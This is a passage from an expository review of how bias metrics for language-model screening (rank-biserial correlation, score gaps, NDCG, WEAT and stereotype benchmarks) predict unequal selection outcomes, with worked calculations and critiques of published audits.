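A's top two applicants outrank all four of B's, and A's bottom two outrank none of them. A wins eight pairs and loses eight, so RB is 0. If an employer has two places, A gets both, and ΔDP is +0.5. If there are six places, A gets two and B gets four, and ΔDP is −0.5. Over all quotas, the positive and negative gaps cancel.

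RB does put some limit on the gap at a single quota. Suppose the employer selects a share *p* of A and a share *q* of B. Every selected member of A outranks every unselected member of B, so A wins at least *p*(1 − *q*) of the pairs, which is never less than *p* − *q*. The gap therefore can't exceed A's share of wins, (1 + RB)/2. Applying the argument to B gives the lower limit:

−(1 − RB)/2 ≤ ΔDP(*k*) ≤ (1 + RB)/2.

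When RB is 0, the gap can be anywhere from −0.5 to +0.5, and the ranking above reaches both ends. When RB is 0.2, the range is −0.4 to +0.6. The range is always one unit wide, so a moderate RB doesn't determine which group does better at a given quota.

Vogel, Bellet and Clémençon (2020), in *Learning Fair Scoring Functions*, describe a similar failure in lending, where creditworthy people from two groups are equally likely to outrank a bad borrower. At a threshold of 0.72, the bank refuses 20% of the creditworthy people in each group. At 0.85, it refuses 30% in one group and 60% in the other. A cautious bank may well need the higher threshold, because at 0.72 it lends to about a quarter of the bad borrowers. Vogel and colleagues point out that, for continuous scores, making two such averages equal guarantees only that the groups are treated equally at some threshold. That threshold is unknown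 in advance and may be useless in practice. Borkan and colleagues proved much the same about their average equality gap. In one of their simulations, a subgroup's scores had the same means as the rest but were more spread out, and none of their metrics showed a difference.

One possible response is to give the top of the list more weight. *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings* (Schumacher, Sikdar and colleagues, 2023) compares eleven metrics, including RB under the name "pairwise statistical parity". RB does well in that it shows which group is behind, averages zero over random rankings, and ranges from −1 to +1 for any list length and group sizes. But it fails the paper's "deepness" requirement, that a swap near the top should matter more than one near the bottom. In a list of eight like the one above, swapping two neighbours from different groups changes RB by 2/16 = 0.125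 wherever the swap occurs.

*Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics* (Raj and Ekstrand, 2020) reports that many of the alternatives weight each position by the attention a reader is likely to give it. These metrics come from search and recommendation, where attention falls gradually down the page. A common weight for position *k* is 1/log₂(*k* + 1), which is 1 for the first position, 0.63 for the second and 0.32 for the eighth. Averaging these weights within each group in the ranking A A B B B B A A gives 0.57 for A and 0.42 for B, a difference of +0.15. For an employer with two places, this difference has the same sign as the selection gap but is much smaller than the gap of +0.5, and for an employer with six places it has the wrong sign.

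In hiring, swapping two candidates in the ranking matters only if the cutoff falls between them. In an average over several quotas, gaps at different quotas can offset each other, so the average does not determine the gap at any one quota. An auditor who knows the quota can calculate ΔDP there directly. If the quota may vary within a range, the approach of Vogel and colleagues suggests checking several points in the range separately instead of averaging over it.

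### Pools with more than two groups

If a pool has one member of A and one of B, and only one is selected, ΔDP over many rounds equals RB, apart from sampling error. The relation is looser in the résumé pools, which have eight applicants, one from each of eight groups. There, the sum of ΔDP over all eight quotas is the average number of places by which A's applicant ranks above B's, whereas RB depends only on which of the two ranks higher.

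Suppose the Black man finishes one place behind the white man in six of ten pools and four places ahead in the other four. RB is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. The Black man is on average (4 × 4 − 6 × 1)/10 = 1 place ahead, so the average gap over the eight quotas is 1/8, or +0.125. The two numbers have opposite signs because the other applicants who finish between the two men affect the gap but not RB.

The size of their influence can be worked out if the software draws the eight applicants independently. Writing C for each of the other six groups in turn,

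2 × average gap = ¼ RB(A, B) + ¾ × mean of [RB(A, C) − RB(B, C)].

Comparisons of A and B with the other groups carry three-quarters of the weight. The simple identity still holds if A's advantage over B equals A's average advantage over those groups minus B's. This is roughly true when the groups' score distributions differ only by small shifts, but it can fail when the distributions have different shapes.

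At a single quota, a pool affects ΔDP only if the cutoff falls between the two applicants. With two places for eight applicants and a model that has no preference, this happens in 43% of pools, as calculated earlier. In the other pools, the order of the two applicants does not affect the selection gap but still counts fully towards RB.

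## How well the metrics predicted the gaps, and why

On the résumé task, the average score gap (δ) was almost unrelated to the selection gap, while the rank-biserial correlation (RB) was strongly related to it. Cyberey and colleagues measured this with the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line, −1 when they lie on a falling one and 0 when there is no linear relation. The résumé task has 280 points, one for each combination of group, job and model, and the essay task has 200, one for each combination of country, topic and model. Each pool had one place to fill.

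| Metric | Résumés, ΔDP | Résumés, ΔEO | Essays, ΔDP | Essays, ΔEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ | 0.13* | −0.02* | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| EMD | −0.09* | −0.06* | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| JSD | −0.19 | 0.48 | 0.79 | −0.19* |
| RB | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

An asterisk marks a correlation that is not significantly different from zero at the 1% level. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a straight line explains. For résumés and ΔDP, that share is 74% for RB and less than 2% for δ. JSD's correlation there has the wrong sign, since larger differences between score distributions went with slightly smaller selection gaps. The researchers don't explain why JSD does better on ΔEO.

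With 200 points, a correlation of −0.19 would have been significant, so the last column probably uses fewer points. Only 140 of the 5,600 essays have human ratings, and those in the upper half of the ratings count as qualified. That leaves about 70 qualified essays across eleven groups.

RB's lead over EMD and JSD is also smaller than it looks. The researchers compared EMD and JSD with only the size of the gap, but compared δ and RB with the gap including its sign. If gaps followed a normal distribution around zero, a metric that gave only +1 or −1, depending on which group was favoured, would have a correlation of 0.80 with the signed gap. If RB and the gap were jointly normal around zero, RB's correlation of 0.86 would correspond to about 0.70 for sizes alone, which is still far better than EMD or JSD on résumés. δ has a sign too, so the difference in comparisons can't explain its failure.

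### Differences by group and quota

Cyberey and colleagues also calculated the correlations separately for each group, with two places per pool. On résumés, δ, EMD and JSD had positive correlations for some groups and negative ones for others, while RB predicted outcomes about equally well for all groups. The researchers conclude that the common metrics could themselves be biased, in that they predict harm to some groups better than to others. After rescaling every measure to run from 0 to 1, they found that all the metrics except RB understated the disadvantage of white women. For Hispanic men, δ and EMD overstated the disadvantage and JSD understated it.

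The changes of sign between groups could be due to chance. Ten models and four jobs give 40 points per group. Even if those points were independent, a metric unrelated to the gap would have a correlation between −0.31 and +0.31 in 95% of cases, so it could look helpful for one group and misleading for another.

Raising the quota from one place to five improved most of the correlations, which levelled off at about three places. The exception was the correlation for δ on résumés, which stayed between 0.13 and 0.19. RB was the best predictor at every quota, but it predicted least well at the smallest quotas, which are closest to ordinary hiring.

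### Skewed scores

Cyberey and colleagues attribute the difference between the tasks to the shape of the score distributions. The essay scores have a skewness close to zero, whereas the résumé scores are left-skewed and have more extreme values than a normal distribution would. The researchers suggest that the usual metrics may fail when scores aren't normally distributed.

This fits the algebra, because a tail of very low scores can dominate δ without affecting who gets the first few places. But the tasks differ in other ways too, and comparing only two tasks can't show which difference explains the result. Some groups of essay writers probably write better English than others, which would produce large gaps that are easy to predict, whereas the résumé groups differ only in their names. The essay prompt also allows five grades, while the résumé prompt allows only two answers.

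A calculation can isolate the effect of the score distribution's shape. Suppose a model assigns scores at random. No group has a real advantage, but some groups get slightly better scores by chance, which affects both the metric and the selection gap. Let *u* be an applicant's position in the score distribution, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. In a pool of eight with one place, the applicant beats the other seven with probability *u*⁷. Across many such random assignments with large groups, RB's correlation with the gap equals the correlation between *u*⁷ and *u*, and δ's equals the correlation between *u*⁷ and the score at position *u*. The results below assume that there are enough rounds that drawing the pools adds no noise, and that the long tails are exponential.

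| Shape of the scores | δ, one place | RB, one place | δ, two places | RB, two places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long tail of low scores | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| Normal | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Long tail of high scores | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.88 |

δ does better than RB when the scores have a long tail at the high end, even though such a distribution is just as far from normal as one with a long tail at the low end. So the problem is a tail at the low end of the list, where nobody gets a place, rather than non-normality itself. The calculation also suggests that skew is only part of the explanation, because an exponential tail lowers δ's correlation to 0.48, well above the observed 0.13. A heavier tail would lower it further, but the way the researchers combined the models may also be a cause.

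### Pooling ten models

Pooling models that spread their scores to different degrees can lower the correlation between δ and the selection gap, even if δ tracks the gap perfectly within each model. Suppose a gap of 20 percentage points goes with a δ of 0.005 in a model that scores nearly everyone above 0.98, and with a δ of 0.05 in a model that spreads its scores widely. If each model has one group 20 percentage points ahead and one 20 behind, pooling the four data points lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.77. In an extreme case, where one model in ten spreads its scores and δ is practically zero in the other nine, the pooled correlation is 0.32.

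RB avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the applicants. The pooled figure of 0.13 therefore doesn't prove that δ is useless for comparing groups within a single model. But δ can fail there too, as in the Llama 2 example, where δ and the gap had opposite signs. Separate correlations for each model would help settle this, but the published ones combine the models, even when they separate the groups.

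Pooling also makes the correlations look more precise than they are. The seven résumé points for one model and one job share a job description and a comparison group, and the 28 points for one model share that model's tendencies. The usual 95% interval depends heavily on how many of the points count as independent.

| Independent points | Interval for RB (0.86) | Interval for δ (0.13) |
|---|---|---|
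| 280, if all are independent | 0.83 to 0.89 | 0.01 to 0.24 |
| 40, one per model and job | 0.75 to 0.92 | −0.19 to 0.42 |
| 10, one per model | 0.50 to 0.97 | −0.54 to 0.70 |

If all 40 points are independent, RB is clearly ahead, but if there are effectively only ten, the intervals overlap. Other audits have handled dependent points by resampling whole clusters. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), which compares callback rates for Black and white applicants, computes its intervals by resampling 6,006 job postings 2,000 times, keeping the profiles for each posting together. Cyberey and colleagues could resample whole models in the same way, though ten models would give only a rough interval.

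### Using a metric to choose a model

An employer may want to use a bias metric to choose the least biased of several models. To test this use, the researchers first built an "ideal" ranking of the ten models for each job. They squared each model's seven selection gaps, averaged the squares and took the square root, then ranked the models from the smallest result to the largest. Calling this ranking ideal assumes that a smaller gap is fairer, which is a separate question. They then ranked the models from lowest to highest on each bias metric and compared each ranking with the ideal one.

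The measure of agreement is normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which comes from web search and gives the most weight to the top of a list:

DCG = Σ gain(*i*) / log₂(*i* + 1)

NDCG = DCG of the metric's list / DCG of the ideal list.

Here gain(*i*) is the value of the model in place *i* on the list. Chen and colleagues describe the gain as the reverse of the model's ideal rank, so the best of ten models would have a gain of 10 and the worst a gain of 1, or 9 and 0 if the count starts at zero. The formula printed in their paper multiplies the ideal rank by the highest rank, which would give higher scores to metrics that put the worst models first. The multiplication sign is probably a misprint for a minus sign.

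Over the full list of ten models, with two places per pool, RB had an average NDCG of at least 0.95 on both tasks. δ, EMD and JSD all scored lower, and δ and EMD had identical results. For comparison, a random list has an expected NDCG of 0.83. With gains from 10 to 1, its average gain is 5.5 in every place. The weights 1/log₂(*i* + 1) add up to 4.54, so its expected DCG is 25.0, compared with 30.0 for the ideal list.

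| List of ten models | NDCG, gains 10 to 1 | NDCG, gains 9 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal order | 1 | 1 |
| Ideal order with first and fourth exchanged | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Random order, on average | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Exact reverse of the ideal order | 0.67 | 0.61 |

RB's 0.95 is therefore about 70 to 75% of the way from chance to perfect. This is unlikely to be luck, since only 2 to 3% of random lists reach 0.95, and an average over several jobs or topics would reach it by chance even less often. But a ranking with this score can still have mistakes near the top. An employer who picks the model a metric ranks first could get the fourth best, and NDCG would be only slightly lower.

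NDCG is known to give random rankings high scores. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2013) proved in *A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures* that, with this logarithmic weighting, NDCG approaches 1 for every ranking method as the list of items grows. They also proved that it can still distinguish two substantially different methods. NDCG can therefore support the claim that RB ranks models better than δ does, but it doesn't show how well RB ranks them on an absolute scale. A rank correlation such as Spearman's would have been easier to interpret because it averages zero for random lists.

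Scoring only each metric's top-ranked model is more revealing, because a random pick would score 0.50 to 0.55. In the ranking by ΔEO for essays, RB's top-ranked model was second-best and JSD's was sixth-best. RB therefore scores about 0.9 and JSD 0.4 to 0.5, slightly worse than a random pick.

The most worrying result is for the financial analyst and retail jobs, where δ, EMD and JSD all ranked the two models with the largest selection gaps as the least biased. An employer who followed any of these metrics would have picked one of the two worst models out of ten. If such a ranking had the other eight models in the right order, its NDCG would still be between 0.70 and 0.76. Bunched scores might explain the misranking, since a model that gives nearly everyone the same high score has a small δ however unequal its selections are.

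### Flaws in the ideal ranking

The ideal ranking also has errors. Squaring removes the sign of a gap, so random errors no longer cancel out. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, analysed the same problem in summaries of how a model's performance varies between groups. They showed that the expected variance between the observed group results equals the true variance plus the average sampling variance. They correct for this by subtracting an estimate of the sampling variance. On a standard income dataset, differences between groups that had looked statistically significant were no longer significant after the correction.

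On average, a measured squared selection gap equals the true squared gap plus the squared standard error. With two places and 450 rounds per job, the standard error would be about 3.1 percentage points, so models with true root-mean-square gaps of 0, 2 and 4 points would typically have measured gaps of 3.1, 3.7 and 5.1. With 1,800 rounds per job, the measured gaps would be 1.5, 2.5 and 4.3. Noise increases every model's measured gap, but it increases the smallest gaps most, which brings the fairest models closer together. Chance can then easily change their order. Because these models are at the top of the ranking, where NDCG gives the most weight, even a perfect metric might score below 1.

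The results also depend on the choice of white men as the comparison group. Suppose one model selects white men 7 points less often than every other group, and another selects Black women 7 points less often than every other group. For the first model, all seven gaps are 7 points, so the root mean square is 7. For the second, one gap is 7 points and six are zero, so the root mean square is 2.6. The second model therefore counts as much fairer in the ideal ranking, although each model disadvantages one group in eight by the same amount. The choice of comparison group also affects the ranking by each bias metric, so a high NDCG doesn't rule out this problem.

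### When the metric and the outcome share their scores

RB and the selection gap are computed from the same model scores. In a pool with two groups, RB is exactly twice the average selection gap over all quotas, so some correlation between RB and the gap at one quota is guaranteed.

The lottery calculation gives an idea of how much. Even though the lottery had no preference for any group, RB's correlation with the gap was 0.75 for one place, and 0.88, 0.96, 0.98 and 0.96 for two, three, four and five places. Like most of the real correlations, these rose and then leveled off at about three places. Noise from drawing the pools would lower them. With one place and 600 applicants per group, the correlation would fall from 0.75 to 0.58 if each job had 1,800 rounds, or to 0.40 if it had 450.

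The baseline for RB's observed correlation of 0.86 is therefore roughly 0.4 to 0.75, not zero, and 0.86 is above that range. RB can be zero even when selection is very unequal, if a group does well at the top of the list and badly at the bottom. The high correlation suggests that such patterns were uncommon in these ten models, and that a group favoured in one part of the ranking was usually favoured in the rest. This finding about the models is more limited than a finding that RB predicts harm.

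Audits often calculate a bias metric and an outcome from the same scores. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five language models estimate salaries for twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés. From these estimates they calculated the difference in mean salary between men and women, how often each version got a higher estimate than another version, and how often it got the highest, which they call the shortlist rate. If the mean difference and the shortlist rate agree, that is partly because both are calculated from the same estimates.

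### The evidence from pairwise scoring

In the 2024 version of the study, Chen and colleagues repeated the correlations with pairwise-comparison scores, which count a candidate's wins. The results make the role of shared scores easier to see.

| Metric, with pairwise scores | Résumés, ΔDP | Résumés, ΔEO | Essays, ΔDP | Essays, ΔEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| RB | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.74 |

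For résumés and ΔDP, δ rises from 0.13 to 0.85 and practically catches up with RB. The researchers suggest that comparing candidates directly makes δ work better. A simpler reason is that they changed its definition. In the pairwise version, δ is the share of cross-group pairs in which the model prefers group A's candidate in both orders, which is the first term in the formula for RB. If *t* is the share of pairs without a consistent winner, then

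pairwise δ = (1 − *t* + RB) / 2.

If *t* were the same for every comparison, pairwise δ and RB would be perfectly correlated. They differ only because the models varied in how often they gave a consistent answer.

| Model | Résumé pairs without a consistent winner | Essay pairs without a consistent winner |
|---|---|---|
| Starling 7B | 23% | 15% |
| Llama 3 70B | 17% | 43% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41% | 45% |
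| Gemma 7B | 28% | 52% |
| StableLM Zephyr 3B | 64% | 60% |
| Gemma 2B | 39% | 79% |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 48% | 81% |
| Llama 2 13B | 28% | 86% |
| StableLM 2 1.6B | 29% | 94% |
| Llama 2 7B | 56% | 96% |

The formula also shows a defect in pairwise δ, which can be large even when a model has no preference between the groups. RB is 0 for such a model, but δ is 0.42 if 17% of pairs have no consistent winner and 0.26 if 48% do. An auditor who read pairwise δ as a gap would find a large gap in both cases.

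The researchers' plots of the pairwise results leave out models that were inconsistent on more than 55% of pairs, which removes two models from the résumé task and six from the essay task. If the correlations leave out the same models, some of the improvement in δ could come from dropping Llama 2 7B and StableLM Zephyr 3B, whose résumé scores may have been the hardest to predict from. Still, the pairwise results suggest that a metric predicts well when it counts who outranks whom, regardless of its name. The version published in 2025 omits the pairwise results, so its readers see only the contrast between 0.13 and 0.86.

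Cyberey and colleagues have a good reply to the charge that RB is too close to the outcome. An audit should predict what happens when people use the model, and they argue that metrics too far removed from that use may fail. If employers rank applicants, a metric based on ranks is appropriate. On this view, the arithmetic link between RB and the outcome is a reason to prefer RB, and the failure of δ is a useful warning because δ comes from the same scores and still misses the gap.

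The reply is a good argument against δ but a weaker one for RB, because anyone who has the scores to calculate RB can also simulate the selection and calculate ΔDP. Unlike the simulation, RB doesn't require a quota, and it avoids the noise from drawing pools because it uses every pair of applicants. The study could have tested whether these practical advantages make RB a better guide to future selections, but it didn't.

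### How to separate the two

The easiest test would need no new answers from the models. The researchers could split the material for each job, calculating the metrics from three of the six résumés and 50 of the 100 names, and the selection gaps from the rest. Luck in one half is unrelated to luck in the other, so the lottery model's correlation would fall to zero. Any correlation that remained would reflect preferences that carry over to new applicants. The researchers should also test ΔDP from the first half as a predictor, alongside the four metrics. If RB from the first half predicted the second half's ΔDP better than the first half's ΔDP did, auditors would have a reason to use RB even when they know the quota.

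Another design would use one prompt for the metric and a different prompt for the selection. Results from Keita and colleagues suggest that this would be a much harder test. When they had Llama act as a regular recruiter and estimate salaries from the name and pronouns, they found no significant difference between men and women in any of the six ethnic groups. When they told it to use the entire profile, men received significantly higher estimates in all six, a difference that an auditor using only the first prompt would have missed. With Llama as a senior HR expert, the number of groups with a significant difference rose less, from two to four. The profiles contained descriptions such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women, which may explain part of the change.

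The metric and the outcome can also differ in answer format. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) collects both a score from 0 to 100 and a yes-or-no shortlist decision, so the scores could serve as the metric and the decisions as the outcome. But it found no significant association between surnames and either answer, so there is too little gap in the decisions to test how well the scores predict it. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) also has both ratings and rankings from the same models. The choice of outcome matters because letting a model abstain can reverse a gap, as *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) found for Black and white applicants to software engineering jobs.

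The clearest example of separate formats comes from outside hiring. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) gave 14 models 600 written requests for financial help, with names that signalled race and gender. The models rated each request from 1 to 5 in one task and ranked several requests by priority in another. On average, Asian claimants were rated 0.05 points higher than white claimants but ranked 0.067 positions lower. Black claimants were rated 0.09 points higher than white claimants but had no detectable advantage in the rankings. The average rating gap would therefore have predicted the wrong direction for the ranking gap between Asian and white claimants.

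These effects are very small, and the ranking task also differed in showing several requests at once. The effects are also averages over all 14 models, so they don't show whether the models with the largest rating gaps had the largest ranking gaps, which a validation study needs to test. Lukk has released the raw responses, which would give 42 data points for that test, three comparisons for each of the 14 models.

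Such a study would also update the evidence. The ten models that Cyberey and colleagues used date from 2023 and 2024, and nobody appears to have rerun their comparison on newer ones. Lukk's models include GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Tan and colleagues had 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, compare résumés directly and also score them one at a time. Résumés with cues for Chinese men had the best average rank in both settings. Indian candidates ranked worst in the direct comparisons, and Malay women ranked worst in the scoring. Some models had only small differences between groups but still gave many equally qualified versions less than the top score. Tan and colleagues suggest that small shifts in score can decide who reaches the shortlist. The weakness of average scores may therefore persist in newer models, but their study doesn't test whether any metric predicts the outcome.

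## Do association tests and stereotype benchmarks predict unequal outcomes?

Association tests and stereotype benchmarks measure whether a model links groups with traits. An auditor might check whether "woman" lies closer to "family" than to "career" in the model's representation of words, or whether the model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to the same sentence about another group. These tests don't involve choosing anyone, so the outcome, such as a gap in selection rates, comes from a separate task. The correlation between RB and the selection gap was high partly because both came from the same scores. No formula connects a stereotype test to a hiring decision, so a high correlation here would be evidence that stereotypes carry over into decisions.

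Most researchers who have looked for a correlation between these bias scores and unequal outcomes found it weak or inconsistent. A model's stereotypes may have little to do with its decisions. But a weak correlation can also come from noisy measurements, too few models, or an outcome that hardly differs between models.

### Changing the associations directly

In older language software, each word has one fixed list of numbers, called an embedding, and words used in similar ways have similar lists. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether stereotypes in embeddings predict errors in the software built on them. Their metric was the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). For a word *w*, a set *A* of career words and a set *B* of family words, the association is

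*s*(*w*) = mean cos(*w*, *a*) − mean cos(*w*, *b*),

where *a* and *b* run over the two sets, and cos is close to 1 for words with very similar embeddings. WEAT compares the associations of male words with those of female words and divides the difference by the standard deviation.

The outcomes came from software that works out which person a pronoun refers to and software that detects hate speech. For each, the researchers measured the gap between groups in precision (the share of the software's positive answers that are right) and in recall (the share of true cases it finds). A gap in recall has the same form as ΔEO, with true cases in place of qualified applicants.

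The researchers created models to compare instead of using existing ones. They made an embedding more or less stereotyped, either by removing up to 5% of the training text or by moving words in the finished embedding. To reduce bias, for example, they moved "she" away from "housekeeper" and towards "analyst". They then retrained the application and measured both WEAT and the error gaps. They repeated this for two embedding methods, for English and Spanish, which gave them hundreds of trained models.

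WEAT did not correlate consistently with the gaps. In the pronoun task, it had a moderate positive correlation with both gaps when the embeddings came from word2vec, but no significant correlation when they came from fastText, which builds words out of smaller pieces. In English hate speech detection, its correlation with the recall gap was moderately positive when the researchers altered finished embeddings and moderately negative when they altered the training text, and the two cancelled out in the combined data. The Spanish data showed no overall positive correlation.

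WEAT probably captures something different from what the applications use. A shortage of data is a poor explanation, since the results come from hundreds of trained models. The embedding method alone could reverse an outcome. Before any alteration, the fastText system was 10 points more precise on hate speech against men than on hate speech against women, while the word2vec system was 4 points less precise.

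The experiment tests whether lowering the WEAT score lowers the error gap, which is a narrower question than whether WEAT predicts bias. The researchers chose which words to move by expanding WEAT's own word lists, so they may have changed the test score more than the associations that mattered to the software. Embeddings that differ in WEAT for other reasons might still differ in their error gaps. But the narrower question is the important one for a developer who wants to reduce bias, and the experiment showed that a better WEAT score doesn't guarantee a smaller error gap.

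### Matching the test to the outcome

*On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2022) compared 19 existing models from the generation of BERT and GPT-2, using two association tests. The Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT) adapts WEAT to models in which a word's representation depends on the sentence. The Increased Log Probability Score (ILPS) measures how much more probable a word such as "happy" becomes after the mention of a group. The outcomes were how often toxicity detectors wrongly flagged harmless text that mentioned a group, and how toxic or negative the models' own writing about each group was. For every test and outcome, the researchers used the variance across groups as a model's bias score. They then calculated the Pearson correlation between test scores and outcome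 scores across models.

The 24 correlations ranged from −0.58 to 0.73, and 13 were negative. Seven of the 19 models weren't suited to writing text, so half of the comparisons used only 12 models. At these sample sizes, only three correlations pass the usual 5% significance test: 0.73, 0.67 and, barely, −0.58. About one would pass by chance alone. The stereotype benchmark StereoSet did no better. Its correlations with stereotyping in the models' writing were between −0.32 and 0.10.

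Cao and colleagues looked for mismatches that could explain this. CEAT used pleasant and unpleasant words, while most of the outcomes concerned toxicity, so the researchers replaced its word lists with toxic and non-toxic words. This raised the average of CEAT's nine correlations with the toxicity outcomes from 0.11 to 0.39. All nine were positive with the new words, and one was 0.91. The new words came from the dataset behind one of the toxicity detectors, which might have raised the correlations with that detector's errors, but those correlations rose less than the others did.

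Other corrections helped less. Comparing only the racial groups that appeared in both datasets raised StereoSet's two correlations from −0.08 to 0.19 and from −0.18 to 0.08, but neither corrected value was distinguishable from zero. For religion, some writing-task prompts were toxic or stereotyped, and removing them raised the correlation between CEAT and negative sentiment from −0.42 to 0.11. These corrections suggest that mismatched measurements hide part of the relationship. But the researchers chose them after seeing weak results, and most of the corrected correlations were still not significant.

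Another mismatch is that a model may be trained further between the association test and the outcome, which can add or remove biases. This happened in the experiments by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues and with the toxicity detectors tested by Cao and colleagues. Cao and colleagues also tested models that wrote text without further training, but those correlations were inconsistent too, ranging from −0.58 to 0.67. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) reports that later work found weak correlations when researchers trained a model further for its task (fine-tuning), and stronger ones when they only gave it a prompt. It also cites a stronger link in text summarisation, but *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) describes those summarisers as fine-tuned, so fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation. Still, someone who screens résumés with a chat model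 usually only writes a prompt, so null results from fine-tuned models may not apply.

### Unstable tests and few models

Some association tests did correlate with an outcome close to hiring. In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned five BERT-type models to identify people's occupations from short biographies. They measured an equal opportunity gap, the difference between men and women in how often the model identified the occupation correctly. A variant of WEAT by Tan and Celis correlated strongly with this gap. CrowS-Pairs, a benchmark that compares the probabilities of stereotyped and altered sentences, correlated less.

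Delobelle and colleagues also tested how stable these metrics are. To measure an association, auditors put a word into a sentence that is supposed to carry no meaning of its own, such as "This is the …". The researchers drew 20 sets of professions, ranked them by bias using different sentences, and found that the ranking often changed with the sentence. "There is the …" and "The … is there" use the same words, yet their bias scores were slightly negatively correlated. The results were more stable when the researchers used the model's representation of the word itself, as Tan and Celis do, instead of that of the whole sentence.

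So the more stable approach also gave the metric that predicted the outcome well. That is what one would expect if noise hides a real relationship. When errors in the two measurements are independent,

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of metric × reliability of outcome),

where reliability is the share of a measurement's variance that isn't noise. With a true correlation of 0.6 and reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, the observed correlation would be about 0.27.

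But the result rests on only five models, so it could be a coincidence. If a metric has no relation to the outcome, its correlation over five models will still be above 0.8 or below -0.8 about 10% of the time. If someone tries ten such metrics that are independent of each other, the chance of finding at least one correlation that strong is roughly two in three. Delobelle and colleagues recommend a measure like the one by Tan and Celis, but only alongside a direct test of the application.

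Small samples also make it easy to miss real relationships. The table shows how large a correlation must be to be significant at the 5% level, and roughly how often researchers would detect a true correlation of 0.5.

| Models | Smallest significant correlation | Chance of detecting a true 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.88 | 14% |
| 8 | 0.71 | 25% |
| 12 | 0.58 | 40% |
| 19 | 0.46 | 61% |
| 29 | 0.37 | 81% |

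A test whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with an outcome predicts a quarter of the variation in that outcome (0.5 squared), which would be useful to an auditor. Even with 19 models, researchers would fail to detect this correlation about two times in five. Running more prompts on each model makes the measurements less noisy but doesn't increase the number of models.

### When outcomes disagree with each other

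Lum, Anthis and colleagues compared standard bias tests with tasks that people actually give to chat models. They tested seven models, three sizes of Llama 2 and four of Google's Flan-PaLM, on stereotypes about gender and 40 occupations. The models wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a given job, short profiles of imaginary product users, and reading exercises for people learning English. The researchers classified each text as being about a man or a woman by counting pronouns, then calculated three numbers:

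neutrality = mean of |*p*(male) − *p*(female)|

skew = mean of (*p*(male) − *p*(female))

stereotype = mean of (*p*(fits the stereotype) − *p*(contradicts it)).

Here *p* is the share of texts, and the mean runs over occupations. The standard versions of neutrality and skew use the probability of a male or female word directly after a phrase such as "accountant is". For the standard stereotype test, the researchers asked the model who "he" or "she" refers to in sentences about, for example, a physician and a secretary.

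They then checked whether the standard tests could be used to choose the least biased model. Among the three Llama models, the 13-billion-parameter model scored as least biased on all three standard tests. When the models were compared on three writing tasks with three metrics each, it was the least biased in two of the nine comparisons. Choosing a model at random would be right in three of nine on average. The results for Flan-PaLM were similar.

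Sampling error probably doesn't explain the failures, since with 30 texts for each of 40 occupations, the standard error of a Llama model's skew is at most 0.03. But the nine comparisons involve the same three models, so one unusual model could account for most of the failures. The result is good evidence that a standard test can mislead someone choosing a model, but weak evidence about how often that happens.

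Lum and colleagues also found that a model's bias on one writing task hardly matched its bias on another. A model could be the least biased in bedtime stories but not in reading exercises. This limits how well any single test can predict bias across tasks. If three outcomes are uncorrelated, the squares of a test's correlations with them can't add up to more than 1, so the test can't correlate above 0.58 with all three. Part of the problem is therefore the expectation that a model has one general level of bias for a test to find. Lum and colleagues recommend a separate evaluation for each use, and in the version published in July 2025 they conclude that there may not yet be evidence to justify using standard benchmarks as stand-ins for real-world bias.

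None of the writing tasks allocates resources or opportunities, so they can reveal only representational harm. The study therefore compares two ways of measuring stereotypes, and neither necessarily correlates with ΔDP.

Bias tests also give conflicting results. *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues, 2025) ranked five models with three common methods, using the same nationalities and similar numbers of prompts where possible. The first method was the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), whose questions invite a stereotyped answer. In the second, a language model judged the replies to leading questions, such as why a certain nationality is so entitled. The third used the earth mover's distance to measure how much the sentiment of a model's text changed with the group it mentioned.

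For nationality, Llama 3.1 8B ranked last on BBQ, second with the judge and third on sentiment. For gender, Flan-T5-XL ranked first with the judge and last on sentiment. Two methods that rank a model so differently can't both be good predictors of the same outcome. The researchers compared the rankings by eye and didn't test the models on a decision task, so the study can't show which method, if any, an auditor should trust.

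Their examples suggest why the methods differ. In one BBQ item, a British friend is rude to the guests at an event, and the question asks who is a rude guest. Llama replied that the question wasn't answerable, which BBQ counts as an error and therefore as bias. The benchmark thus partly measures how readily a model commits to an answer. The judge, Llama 3.1 70B, was also one of the five models being judged.

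### Strong associations and near-zero decision gaps

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) is the most direct test so far. It measures what a model associates with a surname separately from how the surname affects the model's scoring of an application. The study uses Chilean surnames, some of which earlier research on more than four million Santiago residents had linked to wealthy neighbourhoods. It ran 1,032 prompts on each of eight recent models, for 8,256 responses.

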